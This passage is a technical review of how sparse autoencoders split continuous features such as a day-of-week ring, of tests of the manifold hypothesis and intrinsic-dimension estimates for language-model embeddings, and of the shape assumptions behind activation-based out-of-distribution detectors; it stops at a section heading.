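The strict limit for capture is hard to meet because the coefficients cannot be negative. Two directions with non-negative coefficients reach only the part of the plane between them. Unless a constant offset shifts the circle, a circle around the origin needs at least three directions, or four if they point north, south, east and west. Bhalla and colleagues support capture with a theorem that avoids this problem by using an idealised encoder instead of the trained one.

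### Eight entries around a circle

Suppose a model represented the time of day on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE covered it with eight entries at midnight, 3 a.m., 6 a.m. and so on, 45 degrees apart. A time that lies δ degrees after one entry is an exact sum of that entry and the next, with coefficients

$$\frac{\sin(45^\circ-\delta)}{\sin 45^\circ}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\sin\delta}{\sin 45^\circ}$$

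At 1 a.m., δ is 15 degrees, so the vector is 0.71 times the midnight entry plus 0.37 times the 3 a.m. entry. At 1:30, both coefficients are 0.54. Between midnight and 3 a.m., the first coefficient falls gradually from 1 to 0 while the second rises from 0 to 1.

Researchers usually interpret an entry by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Here they would find texts about midnight for one entry and texts about 3 a.m. for the next, and might conclude that the model has eight categories. If they labelled every text by its strongest entry, 1:29 a.m. and 1:31 a.m. would get different labels although their vectors are almost identical, and 10:31 p.m. would get the same label as 1:29 a.m.

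Good reconstruction would not rule out the mistake, because replacing every point on an evenly covered circle with the mean of its 45-degree arc would still explain 95% of the variance with only eight means. The coefficients are more informative. About 55% of points on an even circle have two coefficients above 0.25, but almost none would if the activations formed eight tight clusters at the eight entries.

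The penalty on active entries, commonly the sum of their coefficients, encourages this kind of tiling. With exact reconstruction, the sum averages 1.27 for points on the circle if there are four entries, 1.05 if there are eight, and 1.006 if there are 24. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs of these sizes on a circle and found that adding entries reduced the loss slightly. An SAE may therefore divide a continuum into more and more pieces simply because this lowers the penalty.

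### Known shapes and real activations

To see when capture occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. They placed each shape in its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of one position on each of four randomly chosen shapes, which allows 194,580 combinations of shapes. They trained SAEs with 512 dictionary entries on two million such points and varied the number of active entries from 3 to 25.

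For each shape, they selected about as many entries as the shape's subspace has dimensions and measured how well these entries alone reproduced the shape's contribution. The score was highest with around four active entries. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared entries, and with many more, the SAEs began to show dilution.

The peak at four is hard to reconcile with the definition of capture. Four active entries allow only one per shape on average, but most of the shapes need two to four dimensions, and capture requires all of a shape's entries to be active together. The score may have peaked there because each entry represented only one shape, even if it covered only part of that shape. In the same experiment, the clearest groups of entries for individual shapes appeared with about 8 to 16 active entries. The test was also probably easier than one on a real model would be, because the 48 subspaces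 have roughly 128 dimensions in total and did not have to overlap much.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 entries. As more entries were used, the share of a curve's variance that they could rebuild kept rising well beyond the number that capture would need, which indicates dilution. On the day ring, single entries responded to single days. On the years curve, some entries responded to the decade and others to the last digit, so part of the "time" curve reflects how people write numbers.

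Different SAEs divided the same curve into different entries, but the entries' combined coefficients described similar positions along it. An individual entry is weak evidence for a category in the model, because another SAE may place the boundaries elsewhere. Grouping entries by the similarity of their directions, the method Engels and colleagues used, failed to recover the known groups for colours, days and temperature. Grouping entries that were active together worked better, although this comparison used only three entries per concept.

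### Curves and the size of the dictionary

Researchers enlarge SAEs in the hope of finding rarer concepts, but the extra entries may go to common curves. Michaud and colleagues modelled this as a problem of allocating *N* entries among features. They assumed that the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to *i*^(−(1+α)), and that the loss for a feature with *n* entries is proportional to *n*^(−β). If β is small, extra entries keep reducing a curve's loss even when it already has many.

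If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to *N*. If β is smaller, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features. A single common curve can greatly reduce the number of features found. In one simulation, where the most common feature was a curve with a small β and all the others needed one entry each, an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

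Michaud and colleagues do not claim that real SAEs behave this way. They estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often the entries of published SAEs are active. But under their formula, the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, should equal −(1+α). That would make α negative and the problem unlikely, at least over the range they measured.

The number of entries an SAE uses for a curve also depends on the curve's shape. When the distance from the centre varied as well as the angle, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more entries after about two per dimension, one for the positive direction and one for the negative. Engels and colleagues found this kind of variation in the day and month circles, which look more like cones when one includes the strength of the representation. SAEs may therefore use few entries for real curves.

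### Between Monday and Tuesday

Researchers have tested the day ring for continuity more directly than any other curve. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and found that the first moved the activation towards Sunday and the second towards Tuesday. They took this as a sign that the ring represents continuous time.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the test in Llama 3.1 8B with clock times. The shifts were in the expected direction but were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The researchers also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by at most about a minute, while an equally large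 shift along a separate early–late direction changed it by one to two hours. The model thus represents the time of day mostly outside the ring, as an additional term in the sum.

Uncertainty about the day could also fill the gaps, as uncertain labels can between two stages in a cell classifier. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring while staying in line with one of the days. When the days were two or three apart, the activations formed two separate groups. Neighbouring days were too close together to tell whether theirs did too.

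Gupta and colleagues also moved activations around the ring in equal steps. At layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days, whereas at layer 28 it changed much more smoothly. Smooth steering close to the output is poor evidence of continuity because fewer layers remain to amplify or suppress differences. This also weakens the steering evidence from layer 19, though nobody has repeated the temperature experiment at an early layer.

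Gupta and colleagues interpret the seven regions of low sensitivity as seven discrete states, because earlier work found that ordinary activations tend to lie where small changes have little effect. The strength of this evidence varies with the model and the direction of movement. For movement along the ring, the later layers were 3.7 times as sensitive at points between days as at the days themselves in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. Averaged over all directions, the difference was only 12% in Llama and 1% in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues say the link between low sensitivity and ordinary activations needs more study. The seven clusters in natural text are stronger evidence for discrete states because they do not depend on that link.

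Days are also unusually likely to form clusters, because English has seven names for them and none for the points in between. Temperature, age and colour have many intermediate values, so the same tests could give a different result. One could steer along the temperature curve from an early layer and check whether the response changes steadily or jumps at round numbers, or at the boundaries between words such as "cold" and "chilly". Gupta and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

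## Tests that count against the manifold description

Researchers who describe activations as continuous usually assume that the vectors lie close to a smooth surface whose dimension can be estimated. Two recent papers challenge these assumptions. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested whether a language model's token embeddings could come from a smooth surface and concluded that they could not. Schulte and Rügamer allow that data may lie on a manifold, but prove that the usual estimators do not track its dimension inside a network.

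### Counting the neighbours of a token

A language model first replaces each token in the prompt with its *embedding*, a list of numbers from a table. A token's embedding is the same in every prompt because context only enters in later layers. GPT-2's table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, and each row is one point in a cloud.

Robinson and colleagues drew a ball around each token and counted the other tokens inside it as the radius *r* grew. By the rule behind the nearest-neighbour estimator, the count *N*(*r*) grows like *r*^*d* if the tokens are an even sample from a *d*-dimensional manifold, so

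$$\log N(r)\approx \log c+d\,\log r$$

With logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a straight line with slope *d*. For the token "#" in GPT-2, the slope was about 53, so increasing the radius by 5% multiplied the number of neighbours by about 13.

The null hypothesis is that the slope stays the same for all radii below the manifold's reach. Robinson and colleagues reject it at a token if the slope changes significantly (p < 0.001).

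### A noisy ring at three scales

Noise also produces a change of slope, so such a change does not necessarily mean that the data are irregular. Suppose 10,000 points are scattered evenly over a band 0.1 wide around a ring of radius 1. For a typical point in the middle of the band, the counts are as follows.

| Radius doubles from | Neighbours inside | Growth | Apparent dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
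| 0.0005 to 0.001 | Nearly always none | None | 0 |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | 20 to 80 | Fourfold | 2 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | About 630 to 1,280 | About twofold | 1 |

When the ball's radius is smaller than the typical distance between neighbours, about 0.004, the ball contains only the point at its centre. When the radius is between that distance and the width of the noise, the ball covers a patch of the band, and the data look two-dimensional. Once the ball is wider than the band, it can only gain points along the ring, so the data look one-dimensional. Each of these answers is correct only for its own range of radii.

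Robinson and colleagues therefore tested a second null hypothesis that allows for noise. It uses what they call a *fiber bundle*, a surface with extra variation attached to every point, where that variation has the same number of dimensions everywhere. The slope for a fiber bundle can fall as the ball grows larger than the noise, as it does on the ring, but it cannot rise. A significant rise therefore rejects both hypotheses, while a significant fall rejects only the simple manifold.

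### Which tokens fail

The test rejected the manifold hypothesis at some tokens in all four models. The last two columns give the median slope over all tokens.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fiber bundle rejected | Dimension, small radii | Dimension, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
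| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

Robinson and colleagues describe the failing tokens in GPT-2 as ones that can only begin a word, such as "laughable" and "nuance". This is true of 45 of the 68 tokens they list, but such tokens also make up most of GPT-2's vocabulary. Robinson and colleagues describe the failing tokens in Pythia as mostly fragments with little meaning of their own, and those in the other two models as a mixture of the two.

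Robinson and colleagues suggest that words with several meanings may cause some of the irregularities. "Affect" and "monitor", for example, can each be a noun or a verb, and both violate the fiber bundle hypothesis in one model. But Llemma and Mistral have identical token sets, and no token violates the hypothesis in both, apart from possibly a few Cyrillic characters. If ambiguity were the main cause, the same words should often violate it in both models. Robinson and colleagues attribute the difference to training.

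Chance could also have caused the rejections. *HADES* (Lim, Oberhauser and Nanda, 2023), a different test for irregular points, uses the fact that p-values on a manifold should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. About one token in a thousand would then have a p-value below 0.001, which gives about 50, 32, 32 and 50 rejections for the four models. The actual numbers are only slightly higher. Robinson and colleagues write that their p-values account for multiple testing. If the correction covers the whole vocabulary, chance cannot explain the rejections, but if it covers only the comparisons at one token, chance could explain most of them.

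Even then, some irregular tokens would probably remain. Across the four models, 48 tokens have p-values below 0.0001, about three times the number expected by chance. Strictly, a single irregular point is enough to rule out a manifold, because the definition has to hold at every point.

A rejection also doesn't show which assumption failed, a limit that *Exploring Singularities in point clouds with the graph Laplacian* (2023) notes for a related test. Uneven density can cause a rejection even if the surface is smooth. Suppose a token lies in a sparse stretch of a straight line of points, and the density rises tenfold at a distance of 1 on both sides. If 20 points lie within distance 1 of the token, then 220 lie within distance 2. The slope rises from 1 to about 3.5, which counts against both hypotheses although all the points lie on a line. A token in a sparse region between two clusters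 could therefore fail the test even if the surface has no pinch or crossing.

The other possibility is that the data lie on a manifold that bends sharply. The slope rule holds only for radii below the reach, which Robinson and colleagues estimated by looking at plots for a random sample of tokens. They acknowledge that if the true reach is smaller than their estimate, such a manifold could still fit the data.

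### Short embeddings that raise the estimate

In addition to the formal test, the paper argues that the token clouds cannot be manifolds because their dimension varies so much from token to token. At small radii, the middle half of GPT-2's tokens had estimated dimensions between 20 and 531.

Quemy (2026) argues in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* that much of this variation is an artefact. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated vectors of length 1 are nearly at right angles and lie about 1.41 apart. An unrelated vector of length 0.75 lies only about 1.25 from each of them. A small group of short embeddings can therefore be the nearest neighbours of thousands of other tokens, all at almost the same distance. If a token's two nearest neighbours lie at 1.250 and 1.253, the nearest-neighbour estimate of the dimension is about 417,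 regardless of how the other embeddings are arranged.

Quemy ran Robinson and colleagues' code on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens, before and after removing the shortest tenth of the embeddings. The median dimension at small radii fell from 507 to 41, and the share of tokens with a dimension above 300 fell from 82% to zero. The number of formal rejections hardly changed, from three tokens to two, and a threshold of 0.001 would produce about three by chance. Removing the shortest embeddings therefore eliminates most of the evidence from varying dimension, but the few rejected tokens remain unexplained.

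Kataiwa and colleagues reported in 2025 that the estimated dimension of Pythia's token table rises with model size. The same short embeddings account for this result. Quemy reproduced the rise, from 27 for the 160-million-parameter model to 122 for the 12-billion-parameter model. Without the shortest tenth of the embeddings, the estimates stayed between 9.5 and 17 for all sizes. Removing a random tenth did not lower the estimates, so the reduction came from removing the short embeddings, not from the smaller sample.

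### From token embeddings to activations

Anomaly detectors usually use activations from later layers, where each vector depends on the rest of the prompt. Robinson and colleagues argue that context cannot reliably remove the irregularities. They prove that, for almost any choice of transformer weights, the irregular shape of the set of prompts carries over to the output, given enough output tokens. For Mistral, 97 tokens would suffice, based on a median dimension of 48. But trained weights may not behave like typical ones, and the number of tokens needed depends on the same dimension estimates. Robinson and colleagues did not measure whether irregular tokens make responses less stable, which they leave to future experiments.

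In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) accepts the result for the token table but proposes that later layers organise the vectors onto a smooth manifold. In six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the estimated dimension was only 1% to 3% of the number of units. This is evidence for a manifold only if the estimators measure the manifold's dimension, which Schulte and Rügamer dispute.

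### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer's argument starts from a limit on how much a layer can stretch distances. A function *f* is *Lipschitz* if some constant *L* satisfies

$$\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert\le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

for every pair of inputs. Weighted sums, convolutions, ReLU, pooling and the usual normalisation layers all have this property. Standard self-attention, the operation by which tokens in a transformer exchange information, has it only if its inputs are bounded.

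To define dimension at a single point, let μ(*B*(*x*, *r*)) be the probability that a random input falls within distance *r* of *x*. The *pointwise dimension* is

$$d(x)=\lim_{r\to0}\frac{\log\mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

On an evenly covered surface, this probability is proportional to *r*², and the limit is 2.

The theorem is that the pointwise dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next. Every input within *r* of *x* ends up within *Lr* of *f*(*x*), so the ball around *f*(*x*) contains at least as much probability as the ball around *x*. Suppose the probability near *x* shrinks like *r*^*d* and the probability near *f*(*x*) shrinks like *r*^*D*. Then, apart from constant factors,

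$$(Lr)^{D}\ge r^{d}$$

for every small *r*. If *D* were larger than *d*, the left side would shrink faster than the right, and the inequality would fail for small enough *r*. So *D* is at most *d*. For example, a layer cannot turn a curve into a surface. Each halving of *r* would halve the probability on the curve but quarter it on the surface.

A continuous map can still raise the dimension of a set, since some continuous curves fill an entire square. Those curves stretch some short distances by arbitrarily large factors, which a Lipschitz layer cannot do.

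Yet researchers who estimate dimension layer by layer regularly find a rise. In AlexNet, VGG and ResNet networks trained on ImageNet, the estimates rise in the early layers and fall later. Schulte and Rügamer also found an early rise in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, using the last token's vector from each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. At least some of the estimates in each network must therefore differ from the true dimension.

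The contradiction remains even if the activations lie on a union of manifolds. The pointwise dimension depends only on what lies close to a point, so the theorem applies to each manifold separately. When Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension for one ImageNet class at a time in a ResNet-34, the estimates still rose.

They conclude that the estimates are "not at all indicative" of the true dimension. This result concerns measurement and leaves open whether the activations lie on a manifold. The theorem applies in the limit of vanishing distances, but estimators use the distances between actual samples, and at those distances the apparent dimension can rise. Suppose a layer stretches the noise on the ring from a width of 0.1 to 0.5 without changing the ring's radius. When the radius of the ball doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the number of neighbours roughly doubles before the layer and quadruples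 after it. The apparent dimension rises from 1 to 2, although the true dimension is 2 throughout. A rise in the estimates can therefore reflect a real change in the activations without any rise in the true dimension.

### Why the estimates rise

In the early layers of the three language models, Schulte and Rügamer found that the distances to the nearest and the 64th-nearest neighbour grew by similar amounts. This brings the ratios between neighbour distances closer to one, which raises the dimension estimates. For example, two neighbours at distances 1 and 2 give an estimate of 1.4. Adding 10 to both distances raises the estimate to 11.5, but multiplying both by 10 doesn't change it.

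Schulte and Rügamer then looked for the cause of this growth in distance. In the language models, the cause cannot be the number of units, which is 4,096 in every layer they compared. The average angle between vectors hardly changed either. The vectors did become longer from layer to layer, in step with the distances between them, but scaling all directions equally leaves all the ratios unchanged, so greater length cannot explain the rise on its own.

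They found a better match in how evenly the variance is spread over different directions. Let *p_i* be the share of the variance along the *i*-th principal component. The *entropy* of these shares is

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

which is 0 if all the variance lies along one direction and 2.3 if it is spread equally over ten. In language models, vision transformers and convolutional networks, the entropy followed a pattern similar to that of the dimension estimates. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest interpreting the estimates as a sign of how widely the variance is distributed. The similarity of the curves supports this reading, though it does not prove that one causes the other.

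Entropy and estimated local dimension can differ because entropy depends on the whole cloud of activations, while the dimension estimators use only nearby points. For example, ten tight clusters in ten different directions have high entropy but may have a low local dimension. The two measures should agree best when there are no strong clusters.

### Errors in both directions

Nearest-neighbour estimators underestimate dimension when the true dimension is high, so researchers often treat their estimates as lower bounds. Quemy placed point clouds of 5, 15, 40 and 80 dimensions in a 768-dimensional space and obtained estimates of 5, 14, 28 and 45. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points from balls of known dimension and found that the underestimate grew with the dimension.

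The formula assumes constant density around each point. This is realistic on a curve with thousands of points, but less so in 80 dimensions, where halving the distance to the nearest neighbour requires about 10^24 times as many points. Neighbourhoods therefore extend over much of the cloud, including its edge, where the density drops.

Short embeddings shift the estimate in the opposite direction, so it isn't a safe lower bound either. The estimate also depends on the number of samples. For the smallest Pythia model in Quemy's tests, the estimate from two neighbours fell from 161 with 1,000 tokens to 28 with 16,000 and 14 with the full vocabulary.

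### Text as a discrete input

Schulte and Rügamer can state the true dimension exactly for language models, where it is zero at every layer. A vocabulary is finite, so there are only finitely many prompts of any given length, and one could number all prompts of every length 1, 2, 3 and so on. A deterministic network maps each position in each prompt to one vector at a given layer, so one could number that layer's possible vectors too. Any set that one can number in this way has dimension zero.

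This also changes how to interpret the result for token embeddings. Strictly, 50,257 separate points do form a manifold, of dimension zero. Robinson and colleagues' test makes sense only if the tokens are treated as a sample from some larger space, and it applies to that space only at distances greater than the gaps between tokens.

Stored photographs have the same property, because each pixel can take only a limited number of values. Schulte and Rügamer answer that the light in a scene varies continuously and that rounding it to pixel values is a technical approximation, whereas no token lies halfway between two words. The distinction is reasonable, but it concerns what the data represent. Mabrok applies the same reasoning to text, describing words as a coarse approximation of continuous meaning. Under either view, a detector always receives a finite set of vectors.

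### What a formal test can certify

Fefferman and colleagues avoid the problem of vanishing distances by fixing the dimension *d*, volume *V*, reach τ and error ε in advance. Their algorithm returns one of two answers:

1. Some manifold with volume at most *CV* and reach at least τ/*C* has a mean squared distance to the data of at most *C*ε.
2. No manifold with volume at most *V*/*C* and reach at least *C*τ has a mean squared distance to the data of ε/*C* or less.

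The user chooses the probability that the answer is correct. The constant *C* depends only on *d*, and it leaves a range in which both answers can be true. If *C* were 10 and the user asked about a reach of 0.05, the first answer would guarantee a reach of only 0.005, and the second would rule out only manifolds with a reach of 0.5 or more.

A finite sample can show that a fairly smooth manifold passes close to most of the data, or that no very smooth one does, but not that the support is a manifold. Some points can also lie far from the manifold even when the mean squared distance to it is small. With a limit of 0.001 on that mean, 1% of the data could lie at a distance of 0.3, far enough to form a separate cluster of anomalies.

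The test is also far from practical. The number of points it needs is of the order of

$$\frac{N_p\ln^4(N_p/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad N_p=V\left(\frac{1}{\tau^{d}}+\frac{1}{(\varepsilon\tau)^{d/2}}\right)$$

where δ is the allowed probability of error. For a ring of radius 0.9 and ε = 0.001, this comes to about 4 trillion points. Robinson and colleagues add that Fefferman and colleagues do not give the values of key constants, so nobody can run the test as published. They present their own test as a usable alternative, at the cost of estimating the reach from plots.

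### Near a manifold at a stated scale

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) acknowledges Robinson and colleagues' findings and proposes only a weaker claim, that small neighbourhoods of token embeddings lie near a manifold or a small union of manifolds. A testable version would also state two radii between which, for most points, the number of neighbours within distance *r* grows roughly like *r*^*d*. The noisy ring fits this description with *d* = 1 between radii of about 0.1 and 1.

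Neither challenge refutes this weaker claim. A few irregular tokens in every thousand do not contradict a statement about most tokens. Schulte and Rügamer's theorem and their result for discrete inputs concern distances approaching zero, which the claim does not cover. But the claim is no longer about the support, and it does not establish whether the data are connected.

Lim and colleagues choose the radii by enlarging a neighbourhood until its estimated dimension stops changing, then using somewhat larger radii. Medina and colleagues describe another method, by Little and Maggioni, which uses how fast a neighbourhood's spread grows with its radius in different directions. The spread grows in proportion to the radius along the surface and with the square of the radius in directions where the surface bends away, while noise adds a constant amount. If no range of radii gives a stable dimension,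 the weaker claim fails as well.

Where it holds, it is enough to justify several uses of intrinsic dimension. Researchers can compare groups of activations from the same layer, using the same estimator and sample size, as they have done for image classes. They can choose how many coordinates to keep in a compressed description so that the error stays below a given level. They can also compare the neighbourhood of a new input with those of normal inputs at the same scale, or use local dimension to help predict which detector will work.

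A dimension estimate depends on the number of samples and on artefacts such as short embeddings, so it can't be read as a count of the ways in which the data can vary. A rise in the estimate from one layer to the next also does not by itself show that the dimension of a manifold has increased. Schulte and Rügamer recommend reporting entropy alongside dimension estimates to describe how a point cloud changes between layers.

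## What each kind of detector assumes about the shape of normal data

To build a detector from activations, one stores the activation vectors of normal data and fits a description of where they lie. The description gives every new vector an *anomaly score*, and the detector flags inputs whose score exceeds a threshold. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes such detectors as approximations of the support of the normal data, or at least of its dense part. They differ mainly in the shapes that the approximation can take.

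To compare the detectors directly, suppose normal activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 in a plane, and two points are anomalies, one at the centre and one at radius 1.3. A good detector should give both a higher anomaly score than any point on the circle.

### AUROC and the false-positive rate

Most studies evaluate detectors by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of normal inputs the detector accepts against the share of anomalies it accepts, as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a random anomaly has a higher anomaly score than a random normal input, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

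The other common measure is the *false-positive rate at 95% recall*. This is the share of anomalies that a detector accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of normal inputs, so lower is better. The "positives" here are normal inputs, so a false positive is a missed anomaly, not a false alarm.

Neither measure depends on how common anomalies are. If one input in 1,000 is an anomaly, a detector with a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs raises about 50 false alarms for every anomaly it catches, even if it catches them all.

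### One Gaussian, or one per class

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an activation vector *h* lies from a mean μ, in units of the data's spread in each direction. Detectors usually use its square,

$$M(h)=(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix. A deviation of two standard deviations along one principal direction adds 4 to the score, however small that standard deviation is.

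The *global* version fits one mean and one covariance matrix to all normal data, which assumes a single ellipsoidal cloud that is densest in the middle. For the circle, the mean is the centre and the variance is ½ in every direction, so a point at radius *r* scores 2*r*². The centre scores 0, the lowest possible value, while normal points score 2 and the outlier scores 3.4. If a test set contained equal numbers of the two anomalies, the AUROC would be 0.5.

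The *class-wise* version comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018). It computes a mean μ_c for each class and one shared matrix Σ_W, the average covariance within classes, and scores an input by the nearest class:

$$\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues assumes that each class is a Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance. They justify this by pointing to the classifier's output layer. If two Gaussians share a covariance matrix, the quadratic terms cancel in the logarithm of their density ratio, leaving a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, which is the form the output layer computes. But having such an output layer doesn't imply that the classes are Gaussian, because it can also separate classes with other shapes.

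They also found that assigning images to the nearest class by this distance was as accurate as using the original classifier. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) counts this as support for the Gaussian assumption. This support is weak because the accuracy depends only on which class is nearest, not on how the activations spread around each mean.

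*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and rejected this for each class at the 5% level. With thousands of activations per class, such a test can pick up small deviations, so the rejection doesn't establish that the deviations harm anomaly detection.

Applying the class-wise version to the circle means cutting it into four quarter arcs and treating each as a class. The mean of each arc lies at radius 0.9. In the table, the outlier lies just outside the middle of an arc, and a seam is a point where two arcs meet.

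| Description of normal data | Normal point, mid-arc | Normal point, seam | Outlier at 1.3 | Empty centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | 2 | 2 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Four Gaussians, shared covariance | 0.1 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 8.6 |
| Four Gaussians, separate covariances | 1.3 | 7.6 | 20.6 | 105 |
| Four Gaussians, relative distance | −1.9 | 3.7 | −1.7 | 8.6 |

With a shared covariance, the centre now has the highest score, but normal points on the seams score far above the outlier. About 48% of normal points score higher than the outlier, so its AUROC is only 0.52. Two of the arcs are tall and two are wide, so averaging their covariances gives a round one that fits none of them.

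When the covariance is round, the class-wise distance ranks points in the same order as a *nearest-centroid* score, which is the ordinary distance to the nearest class mean. This score assumes that classes are balls of equal size. Neural collapse brings training images close to that arrangement, but new images scatter more widely.

Separate covariances give each arc its own thin ellipse, and the outlier then scores well above every normal point. The detector still misses a point at radius 1.1, which scores 5.2. Estimating separate covariances also takes much more data. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so in a layer with 512 units, the covariance matrix of a single class has no inverse.

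A *Gaussian mixture* adds up the densities of several Gaussians, each with a weight π_j, and uses

$$-\log\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(h;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)$$

as the score. It needs no class labels, because the fitting algorithm finds the components itself. If these were the four arcs, two of them would contribute equally at each seam. Doubling the density there has the same effect as lowering the squared distance by 2 ln 2, from 7.6 to 6.2. The mixture assumes that the data form a few ellipsoidal clusters. With too few components, one of them may cover two clusters and peak in the gap between them.

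### Subtracting what all classes share

Class-wise distance often fails on anomalies that resemble the normal data, such as CIFAR-10 images given to a network trained on CIFAR-100. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to the many directions that carry no useful information. In the paper's CIFAR test, the anomalies differed clearly from normal images only in the 120 directions of highest variance, but all the other directions also added to the score.

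Suppose an anomaly differs from normal data by four standard deviations in one of 500 directions. Each direction adds about 1 to a normal input's score, so normal scores total around 500 and vary by about 32 from input to input. The anomaly adds only 16, which is half of that variation.

The *relative* Mahalanobis distance subtracts the global distance from the class-wise one. In a direction where the classes don't differ, the class-wise and global Gaussians are the same, so their contributions cancel. In a simulation with one informative direction, this raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 1. Ren and colleagues note that the score is equivalent to a likelihood ratio between a Gaussian for the nearest class and one for all normal data.

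The subtraction also discards evidence that an input is abnormal. If an input lies 20 standard deviations from normal data in a direction that all classes share, both distances grow by 400, so the relative distance does not change. On the circle, the subtraction lowers the outlier's score by 3.4 but each normal point's by only 2, so the outlier scores almost as low as a normal point in the middle of an arc.

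### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues avoid fitting any shape. They store the activation vector of every training image and score a new input by the distance from its vector *z* to the *k*-th nearest stored vector:

$$r_k(z)=\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert$$

A *k*-nearest-neighbour detector assumes only that anomalies lie farther from the training points than normal inputs do. With many points on the circle and a small *k*, normal points score about 0, the outlier 0.3 and the centre 1.

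The number of neighbours, *k*, has to be small compared with the number of training points. With 100 evenly spaced points and *k* = 50, the 50th neighbour of a normal point is a quarter of the circle away, at a distance of 1.41. The centre is at a distance of only 1 from every point, so it again looks more normal than the data. Sun and colleagues used *k* = 50 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a ratio of one to a thousand.

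Neighbour distance also gives high scores to normal inputs from sparse regions. If training points lie 0.1 apart in one part of the surface and 0.001 apart in another, a normal point in the sparse part scores 0.1, while an anomaly 0.05 off the dense part scores only 0.05.

The *local outlier factor* corrects for this by comparing each point's density with that of its neighbours. The reachability distance from a point *p* to a neighbour *o* is the distance between them or the distance from *o* to its own *k*-th nearest neighbour, whichever is larger. The local density of *p* is one divided by the average reachability distance from *p* to its *k* nearest neighbours. The factor is the average local density of those neighbours divided by the local density of *p*. With *k* = 2, it is about 1 for the normal point in the sparse part and about 50 for the anomaly. The method assumes that density changes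 gradually, so that a normal point is about as crowded as its neighbours. It fails when the stored data contain a tight group of more than *k* anomalies, because their nearest neighbours are then other anomalies in the group.

Methods based on neighbours have to store all the data. For CIFAR-10 with 512 units, that is 25.6 million numbers, compared with about 136,000 for ten class means and a shared covariance matrix. Yahiaoui and colleagues propose a compromise that divides each class into clusters and stores only the minimum and maximum of each unit within each cluster. An input's score is the number of units that fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting cluster in the predicted class.

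These ranges form a box aligned with the units. When the four arcs are centred on the axes of the plane, the boxes contain every normal point and exclude both anomalies. Rotating the arcs by 45 degrees puts the seams on the axes, and the four boxes then fill a square. This square contains the centre and an outlier in the middle of an arc, so the detector accepts both.

### Why neighbours become less useful in high dimensions

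Halving the typical distance between neighbouring training points takes twice as many points on a circle, but about a trillion times as many on a 40-dimensional surface.

The table shows how this affects detection, assuming one million training points per unit of *d*-dimensional volume and an anomaly 0.3 away from the surface.

| Intrinsic dimension | Typical nearest-neighbour distance, normal point | The same for the anomaly |
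|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0006 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 1.15 | 1.19 |

In 40 dimensions, the anomaly's score is only 3% higher than a typical normal point's, and normal points differ from each other by about as much by chance. The calculation uses the dimension of the surface, not the number of units, so the method can still work in a wide layer if the activations vary in only a few ways.

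### Dividing activations by their length

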